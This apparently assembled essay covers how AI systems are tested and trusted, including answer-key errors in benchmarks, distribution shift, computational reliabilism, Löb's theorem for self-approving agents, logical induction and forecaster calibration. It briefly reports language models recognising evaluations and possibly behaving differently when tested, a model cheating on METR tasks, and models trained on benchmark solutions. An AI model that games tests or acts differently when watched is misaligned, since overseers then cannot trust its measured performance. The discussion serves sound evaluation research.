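Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, but going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only 44% more. The number of questions doesn't depend on the size of the pool or on anything about the program. The inequality holds for any system, whether a neural network or a fuel gauge, so people can measure a program's accuracy this way without understanding how it works.

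The sample must be independent of the program. If the company tests 20 programs and buys the one with the highest score, that score is probably a little higher than the program's true accuracy. To have 95% confidence in all 20 scores at once, the company needs 8,356 questions instead of 4,612. If a program saw the questions and answers during training, it may have memorised them, and its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on the rest of the million.

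### Errors in the answer key

Suppose a program is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, but 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, at random. The program gets a mark when it and the key are both right or both wrong:

> 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

So the program scores 90.5%, and a perfect program would score only 95%. Asking more questions would only measure the 90.5% more precisely. A tester who knew the key's error rate could calculate the program's true accuracy, provided the errors were random. But if the program makes the same mistakes as the key, perhaps because both come from the same textbook, it scores 100%. If it is wrong only where the key is right, it scores 90%.

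Real answer keys can be much worse than this. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for testing AI systems. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The correction came on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The faulty key therefore ranked the models fairly well, even though it was a poor measure of how good each one was.

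Epoch planned a full human review before releasing new scores, so it used the models' flags only to decide where to look for errors in the answer key. This makes using AI to correct the key for a test of AI less circular than it may seem. Physicists similarly used a rough thermometer to build a better one. This method could still miss an error that the models share with whoever wrote the key, and using one model to mark another has the same weakness.

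The key for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, is a set of automatic tests that determine whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of how the solution was written, so they rejected many programs that worked.

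The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve those without having seen the tests, a model that hadn't seen them couldn't score much above 84%, and a higher score would suggest that the model remembered the solutions. OpenAI also said it dropped the benchmark because models had been trained on the solutions.

Because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that were too lenient would mostly be among the tasks that the model passed. The audit therefore shows that strict tests lowered some scores, but it doesn't rule out that lenient tests raised them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

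### Test conditions and ordinary use

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the pool from which the questions came. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image-recognition program, which did very well on ordinary photographs, on familiar vehicles at unusual angles. The program misclassified 97% of the possible poses, often with high confidence. For example, it labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Testing it on more ordinary photographs, however many, would not have revealed the problem. Newer programs may do better.

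If the tester knows what share of cases in use are unlike any in the test, they can at least work out the range of possible accuracy. Suppose a program is right on 95% of cases like those in the test, and 10% of the cases in use are unlike them. It could get all or none of that 10% right, so its accuracy in use is between 85.5% and 95.5%.

A change in circumstances can also make an output less trustworthy without changing the program's error rates. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of a celebrity diagnosed with a rare condition, after which many more people ask doctors about it. Suppose a program gives the right answer for 90% of people who have the condition and 90% of those who don't. If one patient in ten has it, half of the program's positive diagnoses are correct. If many worried but healthy people then come in, so that only one patient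 in a hundred has it, that share falls to about 8%.

Testing a system can itself change the conditions it operates in. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Language models can sometimes recognise that a conversation is probably a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This may not affect their answers, but if it does, even a random sample of test questions measures only how the models behave in tests. Answers that people had already received in ordinary use would be a better sample, though someone would have to find out which were right.

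Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate, and a larger sample wouldn't settle which to use. An employer who wants the work done properly should count them as failures, while someone who wants to know whether a model can get past a check should count them as successes.

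### Questions that nobody can mark yet

A test with known answers can't directly measure how well a system does on questions that people can't answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes replace the answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and accepted only proofs or disproofs written in Lean. They tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, one of which, GPT-6 Astra, solved two (3%). Nobody needed to know the answers in advance, but the method works only for questions that a formal proof can settle.

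Testers can check other answers against later events. A system can estimate today how likely a certain bill is to pass by June, and in June anyone can see whether it passed. Neither the system's training text nor the tester's answer key can have contained the outcome. After enough forecasts, testers can check the system's calibration.

However, forecasts are rarely independent of each other. A thousand independent forecasts would let us estimate a system's accuracy to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. But if they fall into 20 groups, each covering the races in one election, for example, and the forecasts in each group are all right or all wrong together, they count as only 20 independent forecasts and the margin is about 30 points. Results on forecasts for next month also provide little evidence about a system's forecasts for 2050, and the developer will have replaced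 the system by the time those can be checked.

### Believing a program that nobody can follow

Suppose a test has gone well, and a user reads an answer from the program. Does she have good reason to believe it, even if nobody can explain how the program reached it? Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that she can. They were writing about computer simulations, which go through far more steps than any person could check. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, is that a belief based on a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of evidence for its reliability:

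- *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- *Robustness.* Models built in different ways give the same result. Their example is a pair of epidemic simulations, one of which follows individual Italians while the other divides the population into cells on a map.
- *A history of successes and failures* with the methods that the program uses.
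- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": how well the program performs technically, how well it fits established science, and how well its results survive debate among scientists and the public. He contrasts this with transparency, which justifies an output by showing how the program's internal workings produced it, and he thinks users can be justified in believing an output without it.

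Durán's main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It had an AUROC of 0.954 on a set of over 1,850 identity photographs. Durán takes this to mean the program classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but AUROC measures how well a program ranks cases. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't simply found patterns in noise. It could still have learned some difference in how the two sets of photographs were collected, rather than anything about crime. Durán rejects the program despite its technical performance because it has no connection to what anyone knows about criminality.

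This is a good reason to want more than a test score. But Durán also says that it would be epistemically circular to justify the program's outputs by the functions that produced them. This seems too strong. An engineer who opens a fuel gauge can see that the float moves freely without trusting the needle. Similarly, someone who found that Wu and Zhang's program responded mostly to shirt collars would not have needed to trust any of its classifications. The justification would be circular only if the evidence for what the functions did came from the program's own outputs, taken as true.

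Another of Durán's cases suggests that looking inside a system can reveal what a test misses. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described programs that predicted which pneumonia patients were in most danger. In the records, patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals treated them more intensively, so the programs learned that asthma meant low risk. This was correct for patients who received the usual care, so checking the predictions against the records would not have exposed a mistake. But a patient with asthma could have died if a doctor had used the prediction to decide whom to send home. Researchers noticed the pattern in a simple program whose rules they could read. Durán rightly counts the case as support for wider scrutiny, but that scrutiny depended on somebody being able to read the rules.

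Reliability may not be enough for knowledge. Someone who believes, based only on million-to-one odds, that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right but doesn't seem to know it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) draws a similar comparison and concludes that even reliable programs can fail to give knowledge. It proposes a further condition, safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. In practice, safety requires robustness. If a slight change to a scan would have reversed a diagnosis, the diagnosis is not safe, even if the program is right 95% of the time.

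### Which process is the reliable one

Computational reliabilism inherits reliabilism's generality problem. The process that produces an output fits many descriptions, and it may be reliable under some but not others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. One was right for over 99% of lighter-skinned men and 65.3% of darker-skinned women. When it classifies a photograph of a lighter-skinned man, a reliabilist has to decide whether to consider its accuracy for such men, for everyone, or for everyone photographed in that lighting.

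Describing the process very narrowly doesn't solve the problem. Someone who always adds when she should multiply will get 2 × 2 right. If her process is "adding 2 and 2 when asked to multiply them", it is 100% reliable. With descriptions this narrow, a process is perfectly reliable if its answer is true and perfectly unreliable otherwise, so its reliability tells us nothing beyond whether the answer is true.

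Hatherley applies the problem to a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system. If computational reliabilism is right, she might simply defer to whichever of them is more reliable, but that can depend on the group of patients. Here is an invented case:

| Patients | Share of all patients | System is right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95% | 94% | 90.5% |
| Children | 5% | 60% | 80% |
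| Everyone | 100% | 92.3% | 90.0% |

The system is better overall, but for a child the doctor should trust herself. She could also consider narrower groups, such as children with asthma, or those with asthma who live near the hospital. Each narrower description fits the patient better but matches fewer test cases. In a test of 4,612 patients, about 231 would be children, and the 95% margin of error for them is about nine percentage points. If only 12 were children with asthma, the margin would be 39 points, which is close to useless.

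A sensible policy is to use the narrowest group that the doctor can recognise beforehand and that has enough test cases. This doesn't answer the philosopher's question of which description determines whether her belief is justified.

### Silent updates

A test measures one version of a model. Developers often update models to keep up with changes in the world, sometimes without telling users. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses at the same time if each has updated its copy of the model with local data. The newer answer isn't necessarily right, since new training data sometimes makes a model less accurate.

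An update can mislead users even if it improves the overall score. Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 930. If the new version is still right on 95% of those 900, it gets the other 45 wrong. A doctor who had learned from experience when to rely on the system could now be relying on it in those 45 cases. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for situations where even experts can't see why the new version answers differently. Retesting on the old cases would reveal the 45 errors but wouldn't explain why the answers changed.

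### Who vouches for the indicators

Ordinary reliabilism doesn't require anyone to know that a source is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is inadequate for science, because it can't explain why scientists work so hard to verify and validate their programs. They allow a researcher to rely on a reliable simulation, but if she claims that a particular method of verifying it is reliable, she has to give reasons. Those reasons depend on other methods, which must also be reliable. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers can't be trusted if the program that generates them doesn't make them random enough.

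This brings back the problem of the criterion. Durán and Formanek write in a footnote that they can't say where the chain of reliable processes ends. Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) lists how warrant passes from indicators to programs as one of the theory's three main challenges. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) is broadly sympathetic to the theory but also finds that it puts less emphasis on how its indicators make a program reliable. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators.

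Some indicators of reliability require less trust than others. A test on randomly sampled questions with a correct answer key supports a definite conclusion about accuracy, and anyone relying on it has to trust only the sampling, the key and the marking. A scientific community's acceptance of a program is evidence only if the community tends to accept reliable programs, and finding that out would take a record of which accepted programs turned out to be right. So indicators such as acceptance depend on tests like the one with 4,612 questions, which in turn depend on the eyesight, memory and judgement of whoever wrote the key.

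### Deferring to a system as to an expert

Most people trust doctors without being able to check their reasoning, and philosophers have asked whether people should trust AI systems the same way. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) compares two answers. On the preemptionist view, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, a user should replace her own reasons with the verdict of a system that is reliably better than she is. On the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, she should add the system's verdict to her own reasons.

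These views differ less than they seem to. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a system on 95%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they have about a 98% chance of being right. When they disagree, the system has about an 89% chance of being right. So a doctor who uses all her evidence still sides with the system every time, but she is less confident when her own judgement differs. The two views lead to different verdicts only when she has unusually good evidence. If she makes a kind of judgement that she gets right 99% of the time, and the system disagrees, she has about an 84% chance of being right.

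Lange thinks users should defer to the system by default unless the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated it, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. These exceptions are reasonable, but they rely on the user to recognise them. If the doctor who is right 70% of the time overrules the system in a random fifth of their disagreements, her final answers are right 90% of the time instead of 95%. The best argument for preemption is that people who often think they have special evidence would do better to ignore it.

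Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, say that accuracy isn't enough to warrant relying on a system. The system must also communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its answers, and treat them as people whose knowledge counts. But a fuel gauge does none of these things, and a driver whose garage tested it last week has good reason to believe it. Signs of where competence ends are far more useful in a language model, because it answers a much wider range of questions than a gauge. They help a user find the test results that apply to her question, but she may have other ways to find them.

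Researchers can test whether doctors overrule a system at the right moments by scoring the doctor, the system and the two together on the same cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the term complementarity for cases where the pair does better than either alone. They treat a record of complementarity as evidence that the pair is reliable, but point out that it is available only after the answers are known and doesn't tell a doctor whether to trust her own judgment or the system's output about the patient in front of her. Complementarity is also a low standard by itself, since a doctor who is right 55% of the time and a system that is right 60% of the time would meet it by being right 62% of the time together.

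## What a reasoning system can prove about its own soundness

A formal system derives sentences from axioms by fixed rules. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Every sound system is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a very broad class of formal systems can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. The consistent systems in this class therefore can't prove their own soundness, which might have seemed a way to avoid needing an outside test.

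### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a set of axioms about whole numbers. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that a sentence about numbers can also be about proofs. For a system T, let Prov(P) be the sentence that some number is the code of a proof of P in T, and let "P → Q" mean "if P, then Q". The theorems apply to any T that contains basic arithmetic, has axioms that a computer program can list, and meets three conditions:

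- *Checking*: if T proves P, then T proves Prov(P).
- *Joining*: T proves that if Prov(P → Q) and Prov(P), then Prov(Q).
- *Checking the check*: T proves that if Prov(P), then Prov(Prov(P)).

PA meets all of these. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, T does not prove that T is consistent. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

> If T proves Prov(P) → P, then T proves P.

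By Löb's theorem, T can prove the sentence Prov(P) → P only if it can prove P itself, even though the sentence means only that if T proves P, then P is true.

1. There is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to Prov(L) → P. In effect, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P". A result called the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists for any P.
2. So T proves L → (Prov(L) → P).
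3. By *Checking*, T proves Prov(L → (Prov(L) → P)).
4. By *Joining*, used twice, T proves that if Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)), then Prov(P).
5. By *Checking the check*, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)).
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(P).
7. T also proves Prov(P) → P, by assumption. So T proves Prov(L) → P.
8. L is equivalent to exactly that, so T proves L.
9. By *Checking*, T proves Prov(L).
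10. From steps 7 and 9, T proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. Prov(P) → P then means "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

### "If I prove it, it is true"

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes one form of self-trust for a deductive system, in which the system proves, for each sentence, that the sentence is true if the system ever proves it. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do this for every sentence. Peano arithmetic (PA) can do it for 2 + 2 = 4, because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. It can't do it for 0 = 1, or for any unsolved conjecture that has no proof in PA.

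This is no evidence against PA, because a sound system fails in the same way. If a system meeting the conditions proved its own consistency, we would know it was inconsistent, because Gödel's theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can do so. An inconsistent system can, because it proves every sentence. Dan Willard has constructed weaker systems that don't meet the conditions and do prove their own consistency. But these proofs give no reason to trust the systems, since inconsistent systems would prove the same thing.

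Consistency isn't enough for soundness either. Suppose someone adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, it can't disprove the new axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent too. But the axiom is then false, so the enlarged system proves a false statement and is unsound.

### Stronger systems

A stronger system can prove what PA can't. Let PA1 be PA plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if PA proves P, then P". One of these axioms is "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since PA1 also proves that 0 ≠ 1, it proves that PA is consistent. If PA is sound, the new axioms are all true, so PA1 is sound too. But Löb's theorem also applies to PA1, so proving the same things about PA1 requires a further system, PA2, and so on.

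Someone could combine all of these into one system, PA-all, which proves separately that PA is consistent, that PA1 is consistent, and so on. But a program can still list PA-all's axioms, so PA-all can't prove its own consistency, and someone could extend it to a stronger system in the same way. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic would leave nothing out, but no program can list them, so nobody could use them as axioms to check a proof.

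Stronger systems don't help anyone who doubts PA, because each one contains all of PA's axioms. If PA is inconsistent, so is PA1, and PA1's proof that PA is consistent is worthless. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using very simple arithmetic and one principle of induction that PA can't prove. His proof may reassure someone who finds that principle more obvious than PA's axioms, but they need a reason from outside the proof to accept the principle.

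Neither theorem gives a reason to distrust brains or language models. A person doesn't derive her belief that there is a tiger nearby from a list of axioms, and people hold contradictory beliefs without going on to believe everything. A proof of soundness would also do little to show that their beliefs about the world are true. A robot could reason perfectly in arithmetic and still be wrong about what is in a warehouse because someone had taped a photograph over its camera.

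### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes a difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for a machine that acts only on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved in the theory T that the action is safe. Before building a faster successor that follows the same rule, the agent has to prove that building it is safe.

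The agent can prove that whenever the successor acts, T proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor, it must infer from this that the action is safe, which requires Prov(P) → P again. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this implication for an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to do all the successor's reasoning beforehand, so there would be little point in building the successor.

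The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. An agent using PA100 could approve one using PA99, which could approve one using PA98. After 100 replacements, the agent in charge would be using plain PA and could not approve another like itself.

The LessWrong page for *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* acknowledges that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on this problem helps anyone build safe AI. People able to build such a machine might solve the problem along the way. The difficulty also depends on the agent demanding proof. An employer can hire an accountant without proof that all his figures will be right, as long as she thinks it likely enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents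 would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities can still run into paradoxes when it reasons about itself. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a consistent system of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announces a "loophole" in this theorem, which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found at a workshop run by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They used probability in place of truth. In their framework, for any sentence φ and any fractions *a* and *b*:

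> if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

The system is certain of its own probabilities to any stated precision, but not necessarily of their exact values. This imprecision avoids the paradox. Take a sentence G that means "the probability of G is below 0.5". If its probability were 0.3, the system would be certain that this was below 0.5, and therefore certain of G, so the probability would be 1. If it were 0.7, the system would be certain that G was false, so the probability would be 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5. The system is then certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not certain whether it is below 0.5.

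Christiano and his colleagues proved that such probabilities exist but did not show how to compute them. A system with these probabilities would be right about what they are, but they could still be inaccurate about everything else.

### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer could in principle run. It gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process supplies the theorems of a consistent system such as PA. The probabilities are treated as prices for shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true, so traders can buy or sell a share in a sentence with probability 0.6 for 60 cents. The prices form a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

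A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic (PA) gains only limited confidence in PA's consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But its probability that PA has no such proof of any length converges to a value below 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about the inductor's trust in its future probabilities. For each day *n*, take a sentence φₙ, a threshold *p*ₙ, a small margin δₙ and a later day *f*(*n*). Let *w*ₙ be 0 if the inductor's probability for φₙ on that later day is *p*ₙ or less, and 1 if it is above *p*ₙ by at least the margin, with a steady rise in between. Then

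> Eₙ(φₙ × *w*ₙ) ≥ *p*ₙ × Eₙ(*w*ₙ) − εₙ, where εₙ approaches 0 as *n* grows

Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day *n*, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The theorem requires that fast programs can generate the sentences and margins, compute the thresholds from the prices so far, and compute the later days from *n*.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the inductor gives *w*ₙ an expected value of 0.2. Then the expected value of φₙ × *w*ₙ is at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, apart from the error. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on later giving it more than 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for the sentence is low.

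The gradual rise in *w*ₙ matters because of sentences such as "on day *f*(*n*), the probability of this sentence will be below 0.5". If the probability on that day is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false. A sharp cut-off at 0.5 would therefore require the inductor to assign a probability of at least 0.5 to something it could prove false.

The guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no useful bound on the error for any particular day. If the expected value of *w*ₙ also shrinks towards zero, the error may be larger than the quantities it affects, so the theorem guarantees little about future opinions that the inductor considers very unlikely. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The inductor also doesn't make decisions, so it can't by itself replace the agent that wanted a successor.

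The inductor's probabilities also depend on the system that supplies its theorems. Suppose that system is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent if PA is, so all the results about logical inductors apply to an inductor based on it. The inductor will trust its future probabilities while it becomes certain of the false axiom.

### Why a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated

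An earlier theorem concerns forecasts of ordinary events. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day and learns whether it rained before he forecasts again. The forecaster's probabilities are coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability, and he updates them on whatever he learns. Somebody tests him on a selection of days, choosing each day before its weather is known. Among the days selected so far, let π be his average forecast and *p* the share on which it rained. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the following:

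> if the number of selected days grows without limit, *p* − π approaches 0

For example, suppose the tester selects every day with a forecast between 29% and 31%. If there are infinitely many such days, the forecaster must be certain that in the long run it will rain on about 29% to 31% of them.

The proof works because each forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster knows, including his past errors. So whatever has happened so far, he expects his next error to be zero on average. By his own probabilities, his errors tend to cancel out, much as heads and tails do over many tosses of a fair coin.

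Hoeffding's inequality gives a version for a finite number of days. A coherent forecaster must be at least 95% confident that over the next 4,612 days his average forecast will be within two percentage points of the share of days on which it rains. The company that tested a program on 4,612 questions got its 95% confidence by drawing the questions at random, which anyone could check. The forecaster's 95% comes from his own opinions about the weather, so it gives no assurance to someone who doubts those opinions.

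Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so he is also certain that he is calibrated, but his forecasts will probably turn out wrong within a few days. Every coherent forecaster is just as certain of his own calibration, whether his forecasts are good or terrible. This certainty is therefore not evidence that he is calibrated, just as the agreement of Roxanne's gauge with itself is not evidence that the gauge is accurate.

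Dawid himself found the theorem disturbing. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded it 80 times. By his own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was about one in 1.8 billion. An observer would tell him to name higher temperatures. But if he is coherent, his next figure already takes this record into account, and he must still think the chance of exceeding it is one half, so correcting it again would make him incoherent. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as those of a computer system and replace them if they fail, even though this breaks the rules of coherence.

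Kadane was less troubled. He pointed out that nobody could state a complete set of coherent probabilities, because this would require anticipating every discovery that might affect a forecast. If so, a real forecaster who changes his method after 80 misses may just be correcting a rough statement of his opinions.

Dawid later made more modest use of the theorem. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he treats calibration as a "sanity check". Forecasters who fail it are clearly doing something wrong, but a poor forecaster can still pass, for example by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

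The theorem also requires feedback. A quiz contestant who answers 100 questions before hearing any results can coherently suspect that she is overconfident about all of them. So a language model that answers a thousand questions without learning which answers were right can be coherent without being certain that it is calibrated.

### Belot's objection

Oakes (1985) showed that no forecasting system can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. For example, any system will be miscalibrated if snow falls on every day that it forecasts a chance of snow below 50%, and on no other day.

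Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proves that any given forecaster fails to be calibrated on most sequences of weather, in one mathematical sense of "most". He uses a game in which two players take turns deciding the weather, each for as many days as they like. One tries to keep the forecaster calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, tries to prevent it. Suppose the forecaster has been perfectly calibrated over 1,000 days, all with forecasts below 50%. If the spoiler makes it snow on the next 1,000 days with forecasts below 50%, the average error over the 2,000 days is more than 25 percentage points. If the forecaster switches to high forecasts, the spoiler keeps the sky clear. She always gets another turn, however long her opponent plays, so the errors never settle at zero. Because the spoiler can always win, topologists call the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated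 rare and the others typical.

Yet a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated. Belot objects that rationality would then require people to be certain of success even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities. He makes a similar objection in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). Some theorems imply that coherent people must expect their opinions to converge on the truth, and he thinks this counts against Bayesianism because it requires a kind of arrogance.

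An outcome can be typical in this sense without being likely. By the same definition, it is rare for the share of heads in an endless series of coin tosses to settle at one half, but few people would stop expecting it to on those grounds. Some critics argue that Belot's topological conditions themselves require extreme opinions about how frequencies behave. Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot doesn't endorse conditions that strong, and that a better version of his argument is available. He may need only the claim that some doubt about one's own success is permissible. Whether success is rare also depends on the problem. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problem but not for some more complex ones.

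Other Bayesians would give up countable additivity, a rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities. Dawid's proof uses this rule, and without it a coherent person can doubt that her opinions will converge on the truth. But Dawid thought that giving it up wouldn't change his general conclusion, and the calculation for 4,612 days supports him because it involves only finitely many possibilities. A forecaster who rejects the rule must still be 95% confident of coming within two points.

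Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against people who give every claim an exact probability. He thinks it doesn't extend neatly to people with imprecise opinions, who are represented by a set of probability functions. Such a person resembles a committee of forecasters. Each member must be confident of her own calibration but can doubt the others', so the committee needn't be confident that all its members will do well. The committee can therefore be modest, but it would still have to compare its members' forecasts with the actual weather to find out which of them to believe.

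## Whether induction can be given a guarantee that assumes nothing about the world

Induction means inferring what hasn't been observed from what has, and every check based on past success uses it. A committee that compares its members' forecasts with last year's weather learns who did well last year. If it follows the best of them tomorrow, it also assumes that forecasters who have done well will go on doing well. Similarly, a driver who trusts a gauge because the garage tested it last week assumes that it still works as it did then.

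### Hume's dilemma and the counter-inductor

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify such inferences. Logic alone can't justify them, because there is no contradiction in a world where every gauge works through Tuesday and fails on Wednesday. Experience doesn't seem able to justify them either, because using past experience as evidence about Wednesday is already induction.

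Justifying induction with a higher-level inductive principle starts an infinite regress, as Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. For example, someone could justify predictions about the weather with the principle that methods which have worked will continue to work, but that principle is also inductive and needs its own justification.

The rule-circular defence accepts the circle, and argues that induction will mostly succeed because it mostly has. A counter-inductor, who expects the opposite of whatever has usually happened, can defend his rule in the same way:

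> Counter-induction has mostly failed.
> What has mostly happened will mostly stop happening.
> Therefore counter-induction will mostly succeed.

Both arguments start from a true premise and reach their conclusion by using the rule under dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking such creatures why they keep using a rule that never works, and they reply that it has never worked for them before.

Unlike Roxanne, who checked her gauge against itself, the inductor could have got an unfavorable result, because her own rule would have told her to give up induction if it had mostly failed. But the counter-inductor's rule would also have told him to give up counter-induction if it had mostly succeeded. The remaining difference is that he recommends his rule only when its record is bad. Most of us would count that heavily against it, but only because we think a bad record is a reason to expect more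 failures.

The laws of probability don't settle the matter. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone draws nine balls from an urn without putting them back, and three are red and six white. If she thinks that each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, and that every value of this chance was equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. If she knows that the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. Each white ball she draws makes her expect more white balls in the first case and fewer in the second. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because of her prior, the probabilities she started with. She could look for the right prior by finding out how people usually fill urns, but that would also rely on induction.

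### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to make things worse for induction. Suppose every day is either wet or dry, and a method has to predict the next day from the last 1,000. Each possible record of 1,000 days fits two possible worlds, one where the next day is wet and one where it is dry. If we count all these worlds equally, every method is right in exactly half of them, whether it follows the trend, opposes it or tosses a coin. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind for learning algorithms.

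Giving every possible sequence of wet and dry days the same probability is a strong assumption about the weather, though it sounds neutral. About 99.9% of the possible sequences of 1,000 days have between 450 and 550 wet days, so someone who does this is almost certain in advance that about half the days will be wet. She also treats the days as independent, so after 1,000 dry days in a row she still gives rain tomorrow a 50% chance. In slides called *Meta-Induction*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2020) describes this prior as "maximally dogmatic" about frequencies.

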